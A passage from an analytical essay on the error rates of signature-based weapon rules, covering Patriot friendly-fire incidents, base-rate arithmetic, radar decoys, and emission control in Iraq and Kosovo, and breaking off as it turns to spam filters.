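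Narrower criteria would also have carried a risk, since they could have missed a missile that nobody knew Iraq possessed. In hindsight the risk looks small, because anti-radiation missiles are usually launched from aircraft, and the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reported that no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war. The people who set the criteria could not have been certain beforehand that none would fly.

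### The F-16 and the Patriot radar

On 24 March, about 30 miles south of Najaf in Iraq, another Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired a radar-homing HARM, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody.

Much else about the incident is uncertain. US Central Command said at the time that the cause was unclear and that everyone involved had acted as trained, according to Fox News. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) later reported that the crew had left the battery on automatic so they could take cover, and that the radar had mistaken the aircraft for an enemy. The Los Angeles Times wrote that the radar had locked on in preparation for firing, but it remains unclear whether the battery would have fired.

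The accounts also leave doubt about whether the pilot knew the battery was a Patriot. The Defense Science Board says it was "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system". The Air Force insisted that the pilot did not know it was a Patriot, according to a Trench Art article about the clash that draws on Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war. But another F-16 pilot, whom Lambeth quotes, was glad that the Patriots had one fewer radar to target the pilots with.

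Even the lack of casualties has two possible explanations. The crew may have been safe because they had taken cover, or because the radar stood some distance from the main battery, as an unnamed official said in Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003). The board's full report is classified, and its public summary says there is often too little data to establish exactly why these incidents happened.

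If the pilot did take the radar for an Iraqi one, the HARM worked as intended and hit the radar that a person had chosen, but that person was mistaken about who was operating it. A rule against attacking anything that transmitted like a Patriot would have prevented the strike. Another Patriot battery had destroyed the Tornado one day earlier, however, and the rule would also have left the pilot with fewer ways to respond to a Patriot that was about to fire.

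### When targets are rare

On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army study of how people work with the system, counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units during the war. Nine were against ballistic missiles, and two (18 per cent) were mistakenly against friendly aircraft.

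The same two errors look negligible as a share of all coalition flights. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 flights, so Patriots shot down roughly one aircraft in every 20,000 flights. Errors made up a much larger share of engagements because real targets were very rare. The board estimated that friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by about 4,000 to one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an area contains 1,000 emitters, 20 of which are hostile radars. A wide signature matches 95 per cent of the hostile radars and 1 per cent of the other emitters, while a narrow one matches 80 per cent and 0.1 per cent.

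| | Wide signature | Narrow signature |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile emitters that match | 19 | 16 |
| Other emitters that match, on average | 9.8 | 0.98 |
| Share of matches that are wrong | 34% | 6% |
| Hostile emitters missed | 1 | 4 |

A false-match rate of 1 per cent sounds low, but it applies to 980 emitters, while the 95 per cent applies to only 20. In general, let π be the share of emitters that are hostile, known as the base rate, s the share of hostile emitters that match, and q the share of other emitters that match. Then

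share of matches that are wrong = (1 − π)q / (πs + (1 − π)q).

If only two of the 1,000 emitters were hostile, 84 per cent of the wide signature's matches and 38 per cent of the narrow one's would be wrong, even though neither signature had changed. An army that destroys most of an enemy's radars therefore makes its own weapons' later matches more likely to be wrong.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a study of tools that predict violent crime, expresses how selective a rule must be as the ratio s/q. At a base rate of 2 per cent, s must be 49 times q for half the matches to be right, and 931 times q for 95 per cent to be right. The ratio is 95 for the wide signature and 800 for the narrow one.

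When targets are rare, lowering q usually helps more than raising s. Axelsson showed this for software that looks for break-ins in computer logs in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), assuming a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. At a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, about 66 per cent of alarms would be correct if the detector caught every intrusive record, and about 58 per cent if it caught only 70 per cent of them. At a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, only about 2 per cent of alarms would be correct, even if the detector caught every intrusive record.

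Researchers have found the same pattern in language models that check scientific papers for false references. *HALLMARK* (2026) found that if 2 per cent of references were false, about 24 of every 25 that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 flagged would be false alarms. A more cautious model caught fewer of the false references but did better because it raised far fewer false alarms.

In the invented example, the narrow signature avoids about nine wrong strikes but misses three more hostile radars. It is therefore the better choice unless missing a hostile radar is at least about three times as bad as striking the wrong emitter. A commander with bombers on their way to a defended city might think it is, particularly if the other emitters are unmanned. If those emitters include crewed ships, the case for the narrow signature is much stronger.

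### When someone adapts to the rule

These calculations treat s and q as fixed, but their values come from particular tests. A false-match rate measured on a desert range may not hold in a busy port, which has different emitters. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which concerns defences against fraudulent calls and messages, recommends estimating false alarms from the legitimate traffic where the defence will operate. It also recommends reporting results for a range of base rates, because people seldom know the true rate.

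Good measurements are useful only if they reach the people who rely on the system. According to Hawley, operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Developers did not fully correct the problem, and the crews' training did not include the findings.

An adversary creates a further difficulty, because the rate q measures how often a match happens by chance, not how hard it is to produce one on purpose. A company that tests its mail filter only on everyday messages has the same problem.

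Suppose the enemy in the example adds ten false emitters that match the narrow signature 80 per cent of the time, as often as its real radars do. They produce eight more wrong matches, and the share of matches that are wrong rises from 6 to 36 per cent, slightly worse than the wide signature's original figure. If the enemy also changes half its real radars so that they no longer match, s falls to 40 per cent and more than half the matches are wrong, even though the original test was accurate for the conditions at the time.

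Extra conditions make imitation harder only if they are hard for the enemy to copy, and each one adds a way for a real radar to fail to match. A condition that excludes many harmless emitters in a test may be trivial for the enemy to satisfy.

The Department of Defense directive requires evidence that weapons will work as anticipated "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Test teams playing the enemy will find weaknesses that ordinary trials miss, but they can try only the countermeasures they think of. A real opponent can watch which emissions attract a weapon and adjust after each attack. An error rate from such an exercise therefore applies only to the opponent the team imagined, at one level of skill.

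Limits on action and harm are less vulnerable to this kind of adaptation. An opponent who learns to match the signature can cause more wrong strikes but cannot make the warhead larger or make the weapon take a new kind of action. But the opponent may be able to choose where a wrong strike lands, and even a small warhead can kill many people in a crowded street.

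## Radar decoys and false matches

An opponent who knows what a signature contains can try to reproduce it. Armies do this with decoys, which are objects meant to make the enemy mistake them for something else. A weapon that attacks whatever matches a signature will also attack a good decoy, because the decoy matches even though it is not an intended target.

### What counts as spoofing

Spoofing is deliberate, because someone has to arrange for a case outside the intended set to show the signature. A Patriot battery mistook a Tornado aircraft for an anti-radiation missile because the aircraft fitted the missile's signature. Nobody had arranged that match, so it was an accidental resemblance rather than spoofing.

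Radar engineers define spoofing more narrowly. *Radar Operation in a Hostile Electromagnetic Environment* (Doerry, 2014) defines it as generating false signals so that a receiver detects targets or features that are not real. Spoofing therefore produces a false match, whereas jamming overwhelms the wanted signal with another one, so the receiver struggles to find any match. Engineers also call spoofing "deception jamming", which blurs the difference. The broader definition of spoofing also covers a plywood missile launcher that emits no signal.

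Camouflage is a form of withholding, since a net over a real launcher hides a pattern the launcher would normally show. In their RAND study of military image and signal recognition, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues describe camouflage as a way to force false negatives on an opponent and decoys as a way to force false positives.

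| | What reaches the sensor | Deliberate? | Usual error when a match triggers an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Noise that covers the real signal | Yes | Wrongful refusal |
| Camouflage | Little or nothing from the real target | Yes | Wrongful refusal |
| Accidental resemblance | A matching pattern from something else | No | Wrongful permit |
| Spoofing | A matching pattern that someone has faked | Yes | Wrongful permit |

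Armies often combine jamming with decoys. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its jammers and aerial decoys confused Ukrainian air-defence radars, forcing crews to take many of them offline and move them, according to JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for the study of air power.

### False emitters and false aircraft

A false emitter is a transmitter that imitates a radar's signal to draw an anti-radiation weapon away from the real radar. It can satisfy every condition of the Harpy's rule by being in the assigned area during the search, matching an entry in the library and transmitting until impact. The last condition favours the decoy, because a radar crew that notices an incoming weapon may switch off the radar to save itself, but an unattended transmitter can stay on.

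An attacker can use a false aircraft, a drone or other object that looks like an attacking aircraft, to tempt a radar crew to switch on its radar. A crew that keeps its radar silent until an aircraft threatens is also following a signature rule, one that permits it to transmit. The false aircraft matches the signature, and if the crew transmits, it reveals where the radar is.

*Unmanned Tactical Air Vehicles* (1997), a paper from Britain's Defence Evaluation and Research Agency, explains that sensors for detecting radar become much more useful alongside decoys. The sensors can detect only radars that are on, and decoys encourage crews to turn them on. The decoys deceive the crew, but a Harpy that then dives on the radar makes no false match, because the radar is real.

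### What spoofers want, and how often they get it

A spoofer may want to waste the enemy's weapon, protect a real target, provoke a revealing response or direct harm at a third party. One decoy can serve several of these aims, but the evidence varies widely between aims.

The best-documented effect of decoys is wasted weapons, mostly in Ukraine. In Ukrinform's *Iskander missile costs up to $4M*, Yurii Ihnat, a spokesman for Ukraine's air force, said a Russian Iskander missile costs up to $4 million and a decoy it destroys costs up to $25,000. Kyiv Post described an Iskander strike on a mock IRIS-T air-defence unit worth about $10,000. These figures come from one side of the war. People also choose the target of an Iskander, which is a ballistic missile, so these cases show that decoys can fool human operators but provide little evidence about weapons that match emissions themselves.

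Opposing sides can even dispute whether a strike hit a decoy. In July 2024 Russia announced that it had struck two Patriot launchers and destroyed a radar near the port of Yuzhne. Oman Daily Observer's *Russia claims to strike two Ukrainian Patriot systems* (2024) reported that the commander of Ukraine's air force, commenting on videos of the attack, had already said that Russia had hit decoys. Both governments had an obvious interest in promoting their own version.

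It is harder to show that decoys protect real targets. *False Targets, Real Survivability*, published by West Point's Modern War Institute, credits Ukrainian decoy techniques with enabling Patriot units to survive for more than three years. But those units can also move and shoot down incoming missiles, so outsiders can't tell how many would have been lost without decoys.

There seems to be no well-documented public case, with numbers, of a false emitter drawing an anti-radiation weapon away from a radar. A missile that misses is poor evidence that a decoy worked. *Getting Serious About SEAD*, a paper from the London defence institute RUSI, reports that Russian anti-radiation missiles in Ukraine are very unlikely to hit because pilots fire them from so far away. Attackers may not know what happened either. The paper points out that when a radar goes quiet at the moment of impact, the missile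 may have destroyed it or the crew may have switched it off.

### Decoys in the India–Pakistan fighting of May 2025

The four days of fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 provide the best recent evidence of decoys meant to provoke a response. On the morning of 8 May, India attacked Pakistani air-defence radars with the Harpy and the Harop, a newer variant. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) reports that people in several parts of Pakistan recovered debris consistent with these weapons and with the Banshee, a British target drone. India probably used the Banshee as a decoy, a view Layton (2025) shares in a paper for the Australian air force.

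Using Banshees and Harpies together makes sense, because a Banshee could prompt radar crews to transmit and a Harpy could then attack the transmitting radar. India probably flew both, judging by the debris, but we can't tell from debris whether any crew turned on its radar because of a Banshee.

The results are also unclear. India said it had neutralised a radar in Lahore. Pakistan claimed to have shot down 25 drones, but acknowledged that one attack had injured four soldiers and partly damaged some equipment. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Drones, Long-Range Anti-radiation Missiles, and the Next Indo-Pakistan Crisis* calls the number of systems neutralised per drone "almost negligible" and says no commercial imagery confirms India's claims to have destroyed radars at Chunian, Arifwala and Pasrur. Ladwig's *Battlefield Lessons of Operation Sindoor* (2026) is less sceptical,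 and cites open-source imagery that suggests damage at Chunian and Pasrur. Neither assessment separates out the decoys' contribution.

Pakistan appears to have used the same idea on a larger scale. Ladwig cites estimates of more than 300 drones in the first major night attack and about 600 on the night of 8–9 May, with cheap decoys among the armed models. Ladwig infers from the pattern of attacks that the waves were partly meant to get India to switch on its radars so that Pakistan could locate them. Pakistan's military denied launching any drones before the final night.

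India seems to have limited what the drones could reveal. Its air-defence network used radar sparingly, alongside optical sensors, civilian reports and electronic intelligence. According to Theatrum Belli's *Guerre indo-pakistanaise*, India intercepted most of the threats without keeping its radars on constantly, which made the radars hard to locate. This does not independently confirm Ladwig's figures, since both accounts draw on the same Swiss study.

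### Turning a weapon on a third party

A spoofer could also use a false signature to make one party's weapon strike another party. Suppose a militia wants a neutral country to turn against an army that uses anti-radiation drones. If the militia can make something the neutral country owns look like a hostile radar, one of the army's drones may attack it.

This is the most serious aim for anyone who writes a permission rule, because the rule then authorises the harm. The militia needs no explosives of its own, because the army has supplied them and decided in advance to use them on whatever matches. The army's drone works as designed, and its records may afterwards show a correct match. The instruction planted in a support ticket similarly exploited access that the company had already granted to an email agent.

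Redirected harm also weakens the army's incentive to fix the rule. Missiles wasted on decoys cost the army money, which gives it a reason to improve the signature. It may feel less pressure to do so when the missiles harm strangers instead, especially if a stricter signature would miss more enemy radars.

There seems to be no well-documented public case of a spoofer deliberately redirecting an anti-radiation weapon in this way. Such a case would be hard to prove because the wreckage would look the same as after an ordinary mistake. Investigators would need a recording of the false signal and evidence of who sent it. The lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has tried, and it gives no reason to think the practice is common.

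Bystanders can also suffer without anyone intending it. An army that sets up a decoy to protect its radar may care only about diverting the missile, which may then land where there are people.

### Fifty decoys among a thousand emitters

The earlier invented example had 1,000 emitters, of which 20 were hostile radars. The narrow signature matched 16 of the hostile radars and, on average, 0.98 of the other emitters, so about 6 per cent of its matches were wrong. Suppose the enemy now adds 50 decoys that match 80 per cent of the time, as often as its real radars do. They add 40 wrong matches:

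share of matches that are wrong = (0.98 + 40) / (16 + 0.98 + 40) ≈ 72%.

Nobody has changed the signature, and engineers who repeated their first test would get the same reassuring result.

If every match is equally likely to attract a weapon and every weapon hits, the army now uses about 3.6 weapons for each strike on a real radar, up from about 1.1. If crews respond to the attack by switching off half of the matching radars in time, and all the decoys stay on, the share of remaining matches that are wrong rises to about 84 per cent.

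The decoys also remove most of the benefit of a narrow signature. Suppose they match the wide signature 95 per cent of the time, again as often as real radars do. About 75 per cent of the wide signature's matches are then wrong, compared with 72 per cent of the narrow one's. Without decoys, the figures were 34 and 6 per cent. To reduce the narrow signature's figure to 10 per cent, engineers would have to make it reject more than 98 per cent of the decoys while still accepting 80 per cent of the real radars.

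### What a false match costs

Whether an enemy would bother to deploy 50 decoys depends on what they cost and what they achieve. Let k be the cost of a decoy, p the chance that it produces a false match, and B the benefit of a false match to the spoofer, which may be a loss prevented or a harm caused. If each decoy can produce only one match, a match costs k/p on average. Spoofing pays when

k/p < B.

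With Ihnat's upper figures, k is $25,000 and B, counting only the price of the missile, is $4 million. The decoys cost less than the missiles fired at them if more than one in 160 draws a missile. Ukraine also keeps whatever the missile would otherwise have destroyed.

Defenders have less incentive to make an attacker waste weapons when those weapons are cheap. The British paper gives Gulf War prices of $257,000 for a HARM and $498 for an unguided bomb with a broadly similar warhead. A $25,000 decoy that drew a single HARM would have wasted a weapon worth more than ten times its own price, but 50 of the bombs would have cost slightly less than the decoy.

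The price of the weapon matters less for the other aims. A decoy that protects a radar is worth some fraction of the value of the radar and its crew, even if the incoming weapon is cheap. For a spoofer who wants to harm a third party, B is the value the spoofer places on that harm, which could far exceed the price of any missile. Cheap weapons may make redirection easier, since an army can afford to launch more of them at doubtful matches.

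A spoofer can sometimes add a false feature to something that is already flying. Russia attacks Ukraine with large numbers of Shahed drones, and in late 2025 observers spotted the first one carrying a real R-60 air-to-air missile. Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses* reports that Russian forces have since fitted mock-ups of the missile. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia uses decoy missiles on Shahed drones* reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, expects many interceptor units to pursue such an important target "regardless of the resources spent". The mock-ups can mislead crews because some of the missiles have been real. If Ukrainian crews ignored every R-60 they saw, they would have to accept the risk from the genuine ones.

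Decoys can waste attention as well as ammunition. In Zhang and colleagues' scenario, people review every detection before acting on it, so decoys would occupy those reviewers and might eventually force them to ignore the system.

### Signatures that forbid an attack

A signature can also be a reason to hold fire, as in proposed weapons that would spare anything near a medical emblem. In the Article 36 paper, Moyes objected that such weapons would invite misuse of the emblem and leave it to civilians to identify themselves.

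A protective emblem has to be cheap and simple, because medical staff may need to mark any available vehicle in a hurry, so a fighter can just as easily put one on a truck full of ammunition. The laws of war forbid this, which deters forces that fear punishment or disgrace. But a weapon that never attacked anything bearing the emblem would increase the reward for breaking the law. It would spare a marked truck even while rockets were being fired from it, though a person who saw this could conclude that the marking was false.

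Most civilians have no emblem, so a family car could still come under attack if its engine matched the target profile. Even an ambulance may go unrecognised, because many types of vehicle serve as ambulances and their markings are harder to see in some conditions.

There is still a good argument for the protective check. In any given use, it can prevent strikes but cannot add any, because the weapon attacks only cases in S ∖ P, where P is the set of cases in which the weapon detects a protective sign.

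Moyes's strongest reply is that commanders who trust the check may use the weapon in more places or with less information about who is there. If the check prevented three-quarters of wrongful strikes but an army used the weapon five times as often because of it, wrongful strikes would rise by a quarter. Moyes suggests that operators estimate the expected harm to civilians as if the check might not work. That would keep the check as a backup and remove the excuse for wider use. The weapon is hypothetical, so these arguments can't be tested against a combat record.

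### Seekers that compare several features

Weapon designers can reply that a seeker could require both a radar signal and a matching heat image, so that a transmitter alone would no longer be enough. India's Rudram-II anti-radar missile has an imaging infrared seeker in addition to its other guidance, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs. The British paper concluded in 1997 that no single sensor was a robust solution. A receiver picks out air-defence units because only they search the sky with radar. An imaging radar can also find vehicles that are not transmitting, but it is poor at distinguishing air-defence units from other armoured vehicles.

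Zhang and colleagues also found that combining sensors can reduce the risk from adversarial attacks, which are inputs crafted to make a recognition system fail. They studied ways of hiding from such a system and left decoys for later work. The difference matters because requiring all the sensors to agree makes faking harder but hiding easier, while letting any one sensor trigger an attack does the opposite.

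Suppose the designers in the invented example add a heat sensor and require a match from both sensors. The heat sensor accepts 90 per cent of the real radars that already match, but only 25 per cent of the matching decoys. Even if it rejects none of the other emitters, the share of wrong matches falls from 72 to about 43 per cent, and the army misses one or two more real radars. If the enemy then builds decoys that pass the heat test 80 per cent of the time, the share rises back to about 70 per cent, and the army has gained little except that each decoy now costs more.

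That extra cost can be worthwhile because spoofing stops once k/p exceeds B. By Ihnat's figures, however, a decoy that always drew a missile could become 160 times as expensive before it cost as much as the missile. Ukrainian decoys already imitate more than shape. The mock IRIS-T had a motorised revolving "radar detector", and the Modern War Institute describes teams that reproduce the routine activity around a real battery.

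Keeping the signature secret may not help much. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, an image classifier identified 73 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 8 per cent on pictures altered by attackers who knew everything about it, and to 18 per cent when the attackers knew neither its design nor its training data. The test used a small set of everyday images, so the figures do not apply to missile seekers. They do show that a spoofer can sometimes succeed by practising on a substitute classifier.

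Doerry recommends unpredictability as a defence for radars. A radar that varies its pulses at random is harder to fool with false echoes, because the spoofer cannot easily predict what a genuine echo should look like, while the radar's processor has a record of what it sent. An anti-radiation weapon lacks this advantage because it has to recognise signals the enemy chose, using a library of earlier signals that the enemy already knows.

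## Emission control and missing signatures

Besides setting up decoys, a radar crew that fears an anti-radiation weapon can stop transmitting. This is a form of emission control, the military term for limiting one's own radar and radio transmissions to avoid being found or attacked.

Withholding a signature defeats a rule that acts only on a match. A Harpy's receiver detects nothing from either a battery with its radar off or an empty hillside, so neither a better receiver nor a looser matching threshold can distinguish them. Withholding also takes less knowledge than building a decoy, since a crew can switch off its radar without knowing anything about the weapon's library.

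### The price of silence

A radar must transmit to find aircraft, so a crew that stops transmitting to survive gives up much of its ability to shoot. GAO's *Electronic Warfare* (2001), a report by the US Congress's audit office, says that Yugoslavia's air defences in 1999 "could not be utilized and protected simultaneously".

Air forces call this effect suppression. The 1997 British paper on unmanned aircraft defines a radar as suppressed if the threat of anti-radiation missiles keeps its crew from switching it on. A suppressed radar is intact and can start working again within moments, whereas a destroyed one is lost permanently or at least takes a long time to repair.

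A weapon that ignores a silent radar makes an error only if its owner wanted that radar attacked. If the intended set T contains only radars that are currently helping to shoot at aircraft, a silent radar lies outside T and the weapon should leave it alone. If T contains every enemy air-defence radar, the same inaction is a wrongful refusal. Commanders often want both to bring today's bombers back safely and to face fewer radars tomorrow, so they may judge the same result differently at different times.

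The crew faces a choice too. Let p be the chance that transmitting leads to a successful strike on the radar, L the loss if it does, and v the value of what the crew could achieve by transmitting. Silence pays when

pL > v.

A weapon can therefore suppress many more radars than it hits, provided that the crews believe p is high.

### Iraq in 1991

*Kosovo and the Continuing SEAD Challenge* (2002), by Benjamin Lambeth, an analyst at the RAND research institute, compares two air campaigns in which air-defence crews faced this choice (SEAD stands for the suppression of enemy air defences). Lambeth writes that when a US-led coalition began bombing Iraq in January 1991, Baghdad had the heaviest air defences of any city except Moscow. The coalition used surprise and deception, including unmanned decoys, to get as many Iraqi crews as possible to switch on their radars.

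In the first four hours of the 1991 Gulf War, coalition sensors logged nearly 100 Iraqi radar emissions, and coalition aircraft fired more than 500 HARM anti-radar missiles in the first day. By the sixth day, Iraqi emissions had fallen by 95 per cent. Some of the radars had presumably been hit, but Lambeth attributes the drop mainly to fear, since the crews had quickly learned that transmitting drew attacks.

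The coalition then turned to destroying the defences with ordinary bombs, cluster bombs and Maverick guided missiles. Radar silence gave little protection against these, because none of them needs a radar signal to follow and a pilot who knows where a battery is can aim at that location. GAO notes that the attacks on Iraq's defences worked well while the batteries stayed in one place and kept transmitting.

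### Serbia in 1999

NATO expected something similar when it bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 to end Serbian attacks on Albanians in Kosovo. But Serbian crews dispersed many of their missile batteries before the first strikes, kept moving them and left most radars off. A US Marine commander said the crews would transmit for 20 seconds and then shut down. These bursts let them search for aircraft while keeping p low. Lambeth thinks NATO should have expected this, because Iraqi crews had developed the same tactics under the no-fly zones that followed the 1991 war.

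NATO aircraft fired at least 743 HARMs. According to Lambeth's *NATO's Air War for Kosovo* (2001), 389 of them were fired at radars of the SA-6, a Soviet-designed mobile missile system. In the last week of the campaign, NATO could confirm the destruction of only three of about 25 SA-6 batteries. Even if HARMs destroyed all three, NATO fired about 130 of them at SA-6 radars for each confirmed loss. Actual losses may have been higher, since such strikes are hard to confirm.

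Keeping their radars off seems to have protected crews best when they could also move. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, 10 per cent of SA-6 batteries were destroyed, compared with 67 per cent of SA-2 battalions and 70 per cent of SA-3 battalions. The SA-2 and SA-3 are older and take longer to pack up and drive away.

The Serbian side also did badly. It fired more than 800 missiles and shot down two aircraft, an F-117 stealth aircraft and an F-16. Perhaps a third of the missiles were guided. Crews fired many of the rest without radar, which let them keep shooting without exposing themselves but gave them little chance of hitting anything.

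### Failure or success?

The argument that the HARM failed is based on how much of the Serbian air defense system survived. In lessons from the campaign reproduced in *Emerging Trends in Air Defense*, American commanders conceded that 78 days of hard fighting had caused "little degradation" of the system. Serbian crews were still firing missiles on the last day. Major General Bruce Carlson, who was responsible for the US Air Force's operational requirements, said in Tirpak's *Dealing With Air Defenses* (1999), "If they're not emitting, then you're not suppressing very much."

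NATO had to fly thousands of missions just to guard against the surviving air defenses, long after planners had hoped to give those aircraft other work. GAO adds that NATO also had to bomb from higher up and keep low-flying Apache helicopters out of combat. However, the HARM's shortcomings only partly explain the altitude. According to Lambeth, NATO stayed above 15,000 feet mainly because of guns and shoulder-fired missiles, many of which work without radar.

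Cohen and Shelton (1999), the US defence secretary and the country's most senior officer, argued in *Kosovo After-Action Review* that suppression had worked. They told senators that constant pressure had forced the Serbs to hide their systems, limit their radar time and sometimes fire without guidance. They had an interest in presenting the war as a success, but Lambeth, who is much more critical of the campaign, agrees that emission control and constant movement "significantly decreased" the defences' effectiveness. NATO's air commander, Lieutenant General Michael Short, concluded that the crews were trying to survive rather than "being willing to die to shoot down an airplane".

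The second reading is more convincing if the aim was to protect aircraft. Carlson treats a silent radar as a failure of suppression, but under the British definition a radar is suppressed if its operators keep it silent for fear of missiles. The HARM was not the only reason for NATO's low losses, though. Pilots also relied on jamming, evasive flying and 1,479 towed decoys, and American specialists reportedly fed false targets into Serbian air-defence computers.

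Suppression also lasts only as long as the threat does, so an air force has to renew the threat on every raid unless it destroys the radar. According to press accounts of how Serbia shot down the F-117, commanders had already recalled nearby F-16s whose HARMs might have deterred the battery from transmitting.

### The pressure to loosen the rule

When hostile radars stop emitting, a weapon's later matches become less reliable, just as they do when radars are destroyed. In the earlier invented example, about 6 per cent of the narrow signature's matches were wrong. Suppose that hostile emissions fall by 95 per cent, as they did in Iraq, while the other emitters continue as before. The signature now matches, on average, only 0.8 hostile radars against 0.98 other emitters, so 55 per cent of its matches are wrong. Operators of harmless emitters have no reason to hide them, so these emitters make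 up a growing share of what the weapon can detect.

An army in this position has good reason to tighten its rule. But it also sees fewer targets and more wrongful refusals, which tempts it to attack on weaker evidence.

One way to handle a missing signature is to have the weapon store the emitter's last known position. If a radar switches off, the HARM can keep flying towards that position, and Tirpak explains that the missile is fast enough to arrive before even a mobile radar can leave. This adds few wrongful permits as long as the flight is short, because whatever was transmitting a minute ago is probably still there. The risk grows as the stored position gets older, since after an hour the radar may have left and a family may have stopped at the same spot. A brief emission may also give only a rough position, so the missile can land near the radar and hit something else.

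The Harpy, by contrast, breaks off its attack when the radar stops transmitting. This causes more wrongful refusals, but it also gives anyone it attacks by mistake a way to escape. A friendly radar crew that sees a Harpy coming can switch off the radar, whereas a HARM might hit them anyway.

A pilot can also fire before there is any match. Lambeth reports that well over half the HARM shots in 1999 were pre-emptive, with pilots firing towards places where a radar might come on. According to one account he cites, they did this because an F-16 crew that waited for signs of a launch could never get a HARM to the radar before the Serbian missile reached its target. A HARM already in the air could threaten a radar as soon as the radar transmitted. Serbian silence does not explain all of these shots, since American aircraft had also fired HARMs pre-emptively on the first night over Iraq.

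A pilot who fires pre-emptively judges only that a hostile radar is likely to be in the area, without assessing a particular emission. The missile then homes on a suitable signal if one appears. For the few minutes of its flight, it works much like a Harpy, with the same risk of homing on somebody else's signal. If no signal appears, the missile still comes down somewhere with a live warhead. Many of the 1999 shots were in the immediate area of Belgrade, a city of more than a million people.

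Another answer is to use loitering weapons, which wait for a radar to transmit. StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2016) attributes much of their popularity to their ability to handle countermeasures such as switching a radar on for only a few seconds, and lists an endurance of nine hours for a newer version of the Harpy. After the Kosovo war, Carlson suggested that the US Air Force reconsider a small vehicle that would circle until a radar came on. He thought such weapons would have to be cheap, because they were useful only if an air force launched tens or hundreds of them in advance.

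The longer a weapon searches, the more likely it is that something harmless will match the signature. Suppose harmless emitters that match it switch on at random in the search area, on average once every 20 hours. The chance that at least one switches on during a search of t hours is 1 − e^(−t/20), which is about 5 per cent for one hour and 36 per cent for nine. A weapon that soon finds a real radar avoids most of this risk. If the enemy stays silent, the weapon keeps searching, and its first match may be harmless. In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, a study of 24 loitering munitions, Bode and Watts (2023) similarly argue that as such weapons search for longer and over wider areas, it becomes harder to predict where, when and against whom they will use force.

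Finally, engineers can add a signature that does not depend on transmission. The Mini Harpy, a smaller relative of the Harpy, has both a camera and an anti-radiation seeker to strike "emitting and non-emitting targets", according to IAI's *Mini Harpy* (2025). If either sensor is enough to start an attack, the matching set grows to include whatever looks like a radar vehicle, and a crew can no longer escape just by turning off its radar. The brochure also advertises a "man in the loop" to avoid harm to bystanders. A person who checks the camera picture can catch some of the extra wrongful permits, as long as the radio link to the weapon works.

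### What the other side can afford to hide

An army can avoid loosening its rule by making it worse for the enemy to stay silent. NATO jammed the Serbian early-warning radars, which search for aircraft at long range. This sometimes forced missile crews to switch on their own fire-control radars and expose them to HARMs. Jamming raised v because a crew had more to gain from its own radar without the early-warning picture.

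The value v also depends on what the attackers are doing. NATO pilots had great difficulty finding and hitting Serbian troops in Kosovo. Lambeth suggests that if the pilots had been killing troops in large numbers, Serbian army leaders would have demanded a more active air defence. NATO could then have destroyed more missile batteries, though it would probably have lost more aircraft too.

Radar emissions remain a useful signature because a crew cannot make full use of its missiles without them. Most of NATO's HARMs may have destroyed nothing, but they still limited the crews who stopped emitting to avoid them. A signature that the other side can drop freely has no such effect. Spammers who remove a telltale word can usually make the same offer in other words, so v is close to zero and even a small chance that a filter will catch them is reason enough to change the wording. The word may soon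 appear mainly in messages from people who had no reason to avoid it.

But hiding a signature can severely limit one piece of equipment without much effect on the system as a whole. The Serbs linked their defences with buried cables and mobile communications centres, so some radars could stay silent as long as others could transmit. Radars in the north could pass information on approaching aircraft to batteries in the south that had no active radar nearby. General John Jumper, who commanded US air forces in Europe, complained that NATO never gave political clearance to attack the most troublesome early-warning radars, which were in Montenegro.

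### Aiming without radar

Passive optical tracking is a harder test, because it lets a crew aim without any radar of its own. Serbian crews sometimes tracked aircraft with electro-optical equipment, in effect cameras, which transmit nothing. Air Power Australia points out that this left NATO's suppression aircraft with no emission to lock on to. A battery that aims this way is still active and trying to shoot down aircraft, so it belongs in the intended set, but no anti-radiation seeker can find it.

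A crew that used cameras instead of radar, however, could fight only on some days and against some aircraft. The British paper classes optically guided weapons as short-range and dependent on good weather, while radar-guided ones can work at long range and in any weather. Cohen and Shelton report that clouds covered at least half the sky more than 70 per cent of the time during the Kosovo campaign. NATO's pilots usually flew high enough for much of that cloud to lie between them and a camera on the ground.

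What a crew still loses by staying silent depends on technology. By 2001, GAO was reporting that countries were developing radars that could detect aircraft in shorter bursts and networks that picked up aircraft's radio traffic or engine heat. Each improvement reduces that loss. As crews transmit less, an air force that keeps the same library of radar signals will find fewer of the batteries it wants to stop, even if every entry is still correct.

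## Spam filters and senders who adapt

Spam filtering probably has the longest public record of signature rules facing opponents who adapt. Spammers earn money when people read their messages, so they have a constant reason to work out what triggers a filter. Researchers have studied this contest using real mail for more than twenty years.

Most spam filters work as denylists, so the spammer's main aim is to avoid a match. A wrongful permit puts spam in the inbox, and a wrongful refusal puts a genuine message in the junk folder.

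### Word lists and fingerprints

Early filters mostly searched for telltale words. MCPmag's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003) describes products that looked for "Viagra" or "unsubscribe", on the theory that only spam contained such words. Some genuine messages contained them too, and spammers soon switched to spellings such as "V1agra" and "un$ubscribe", which readers still understood.

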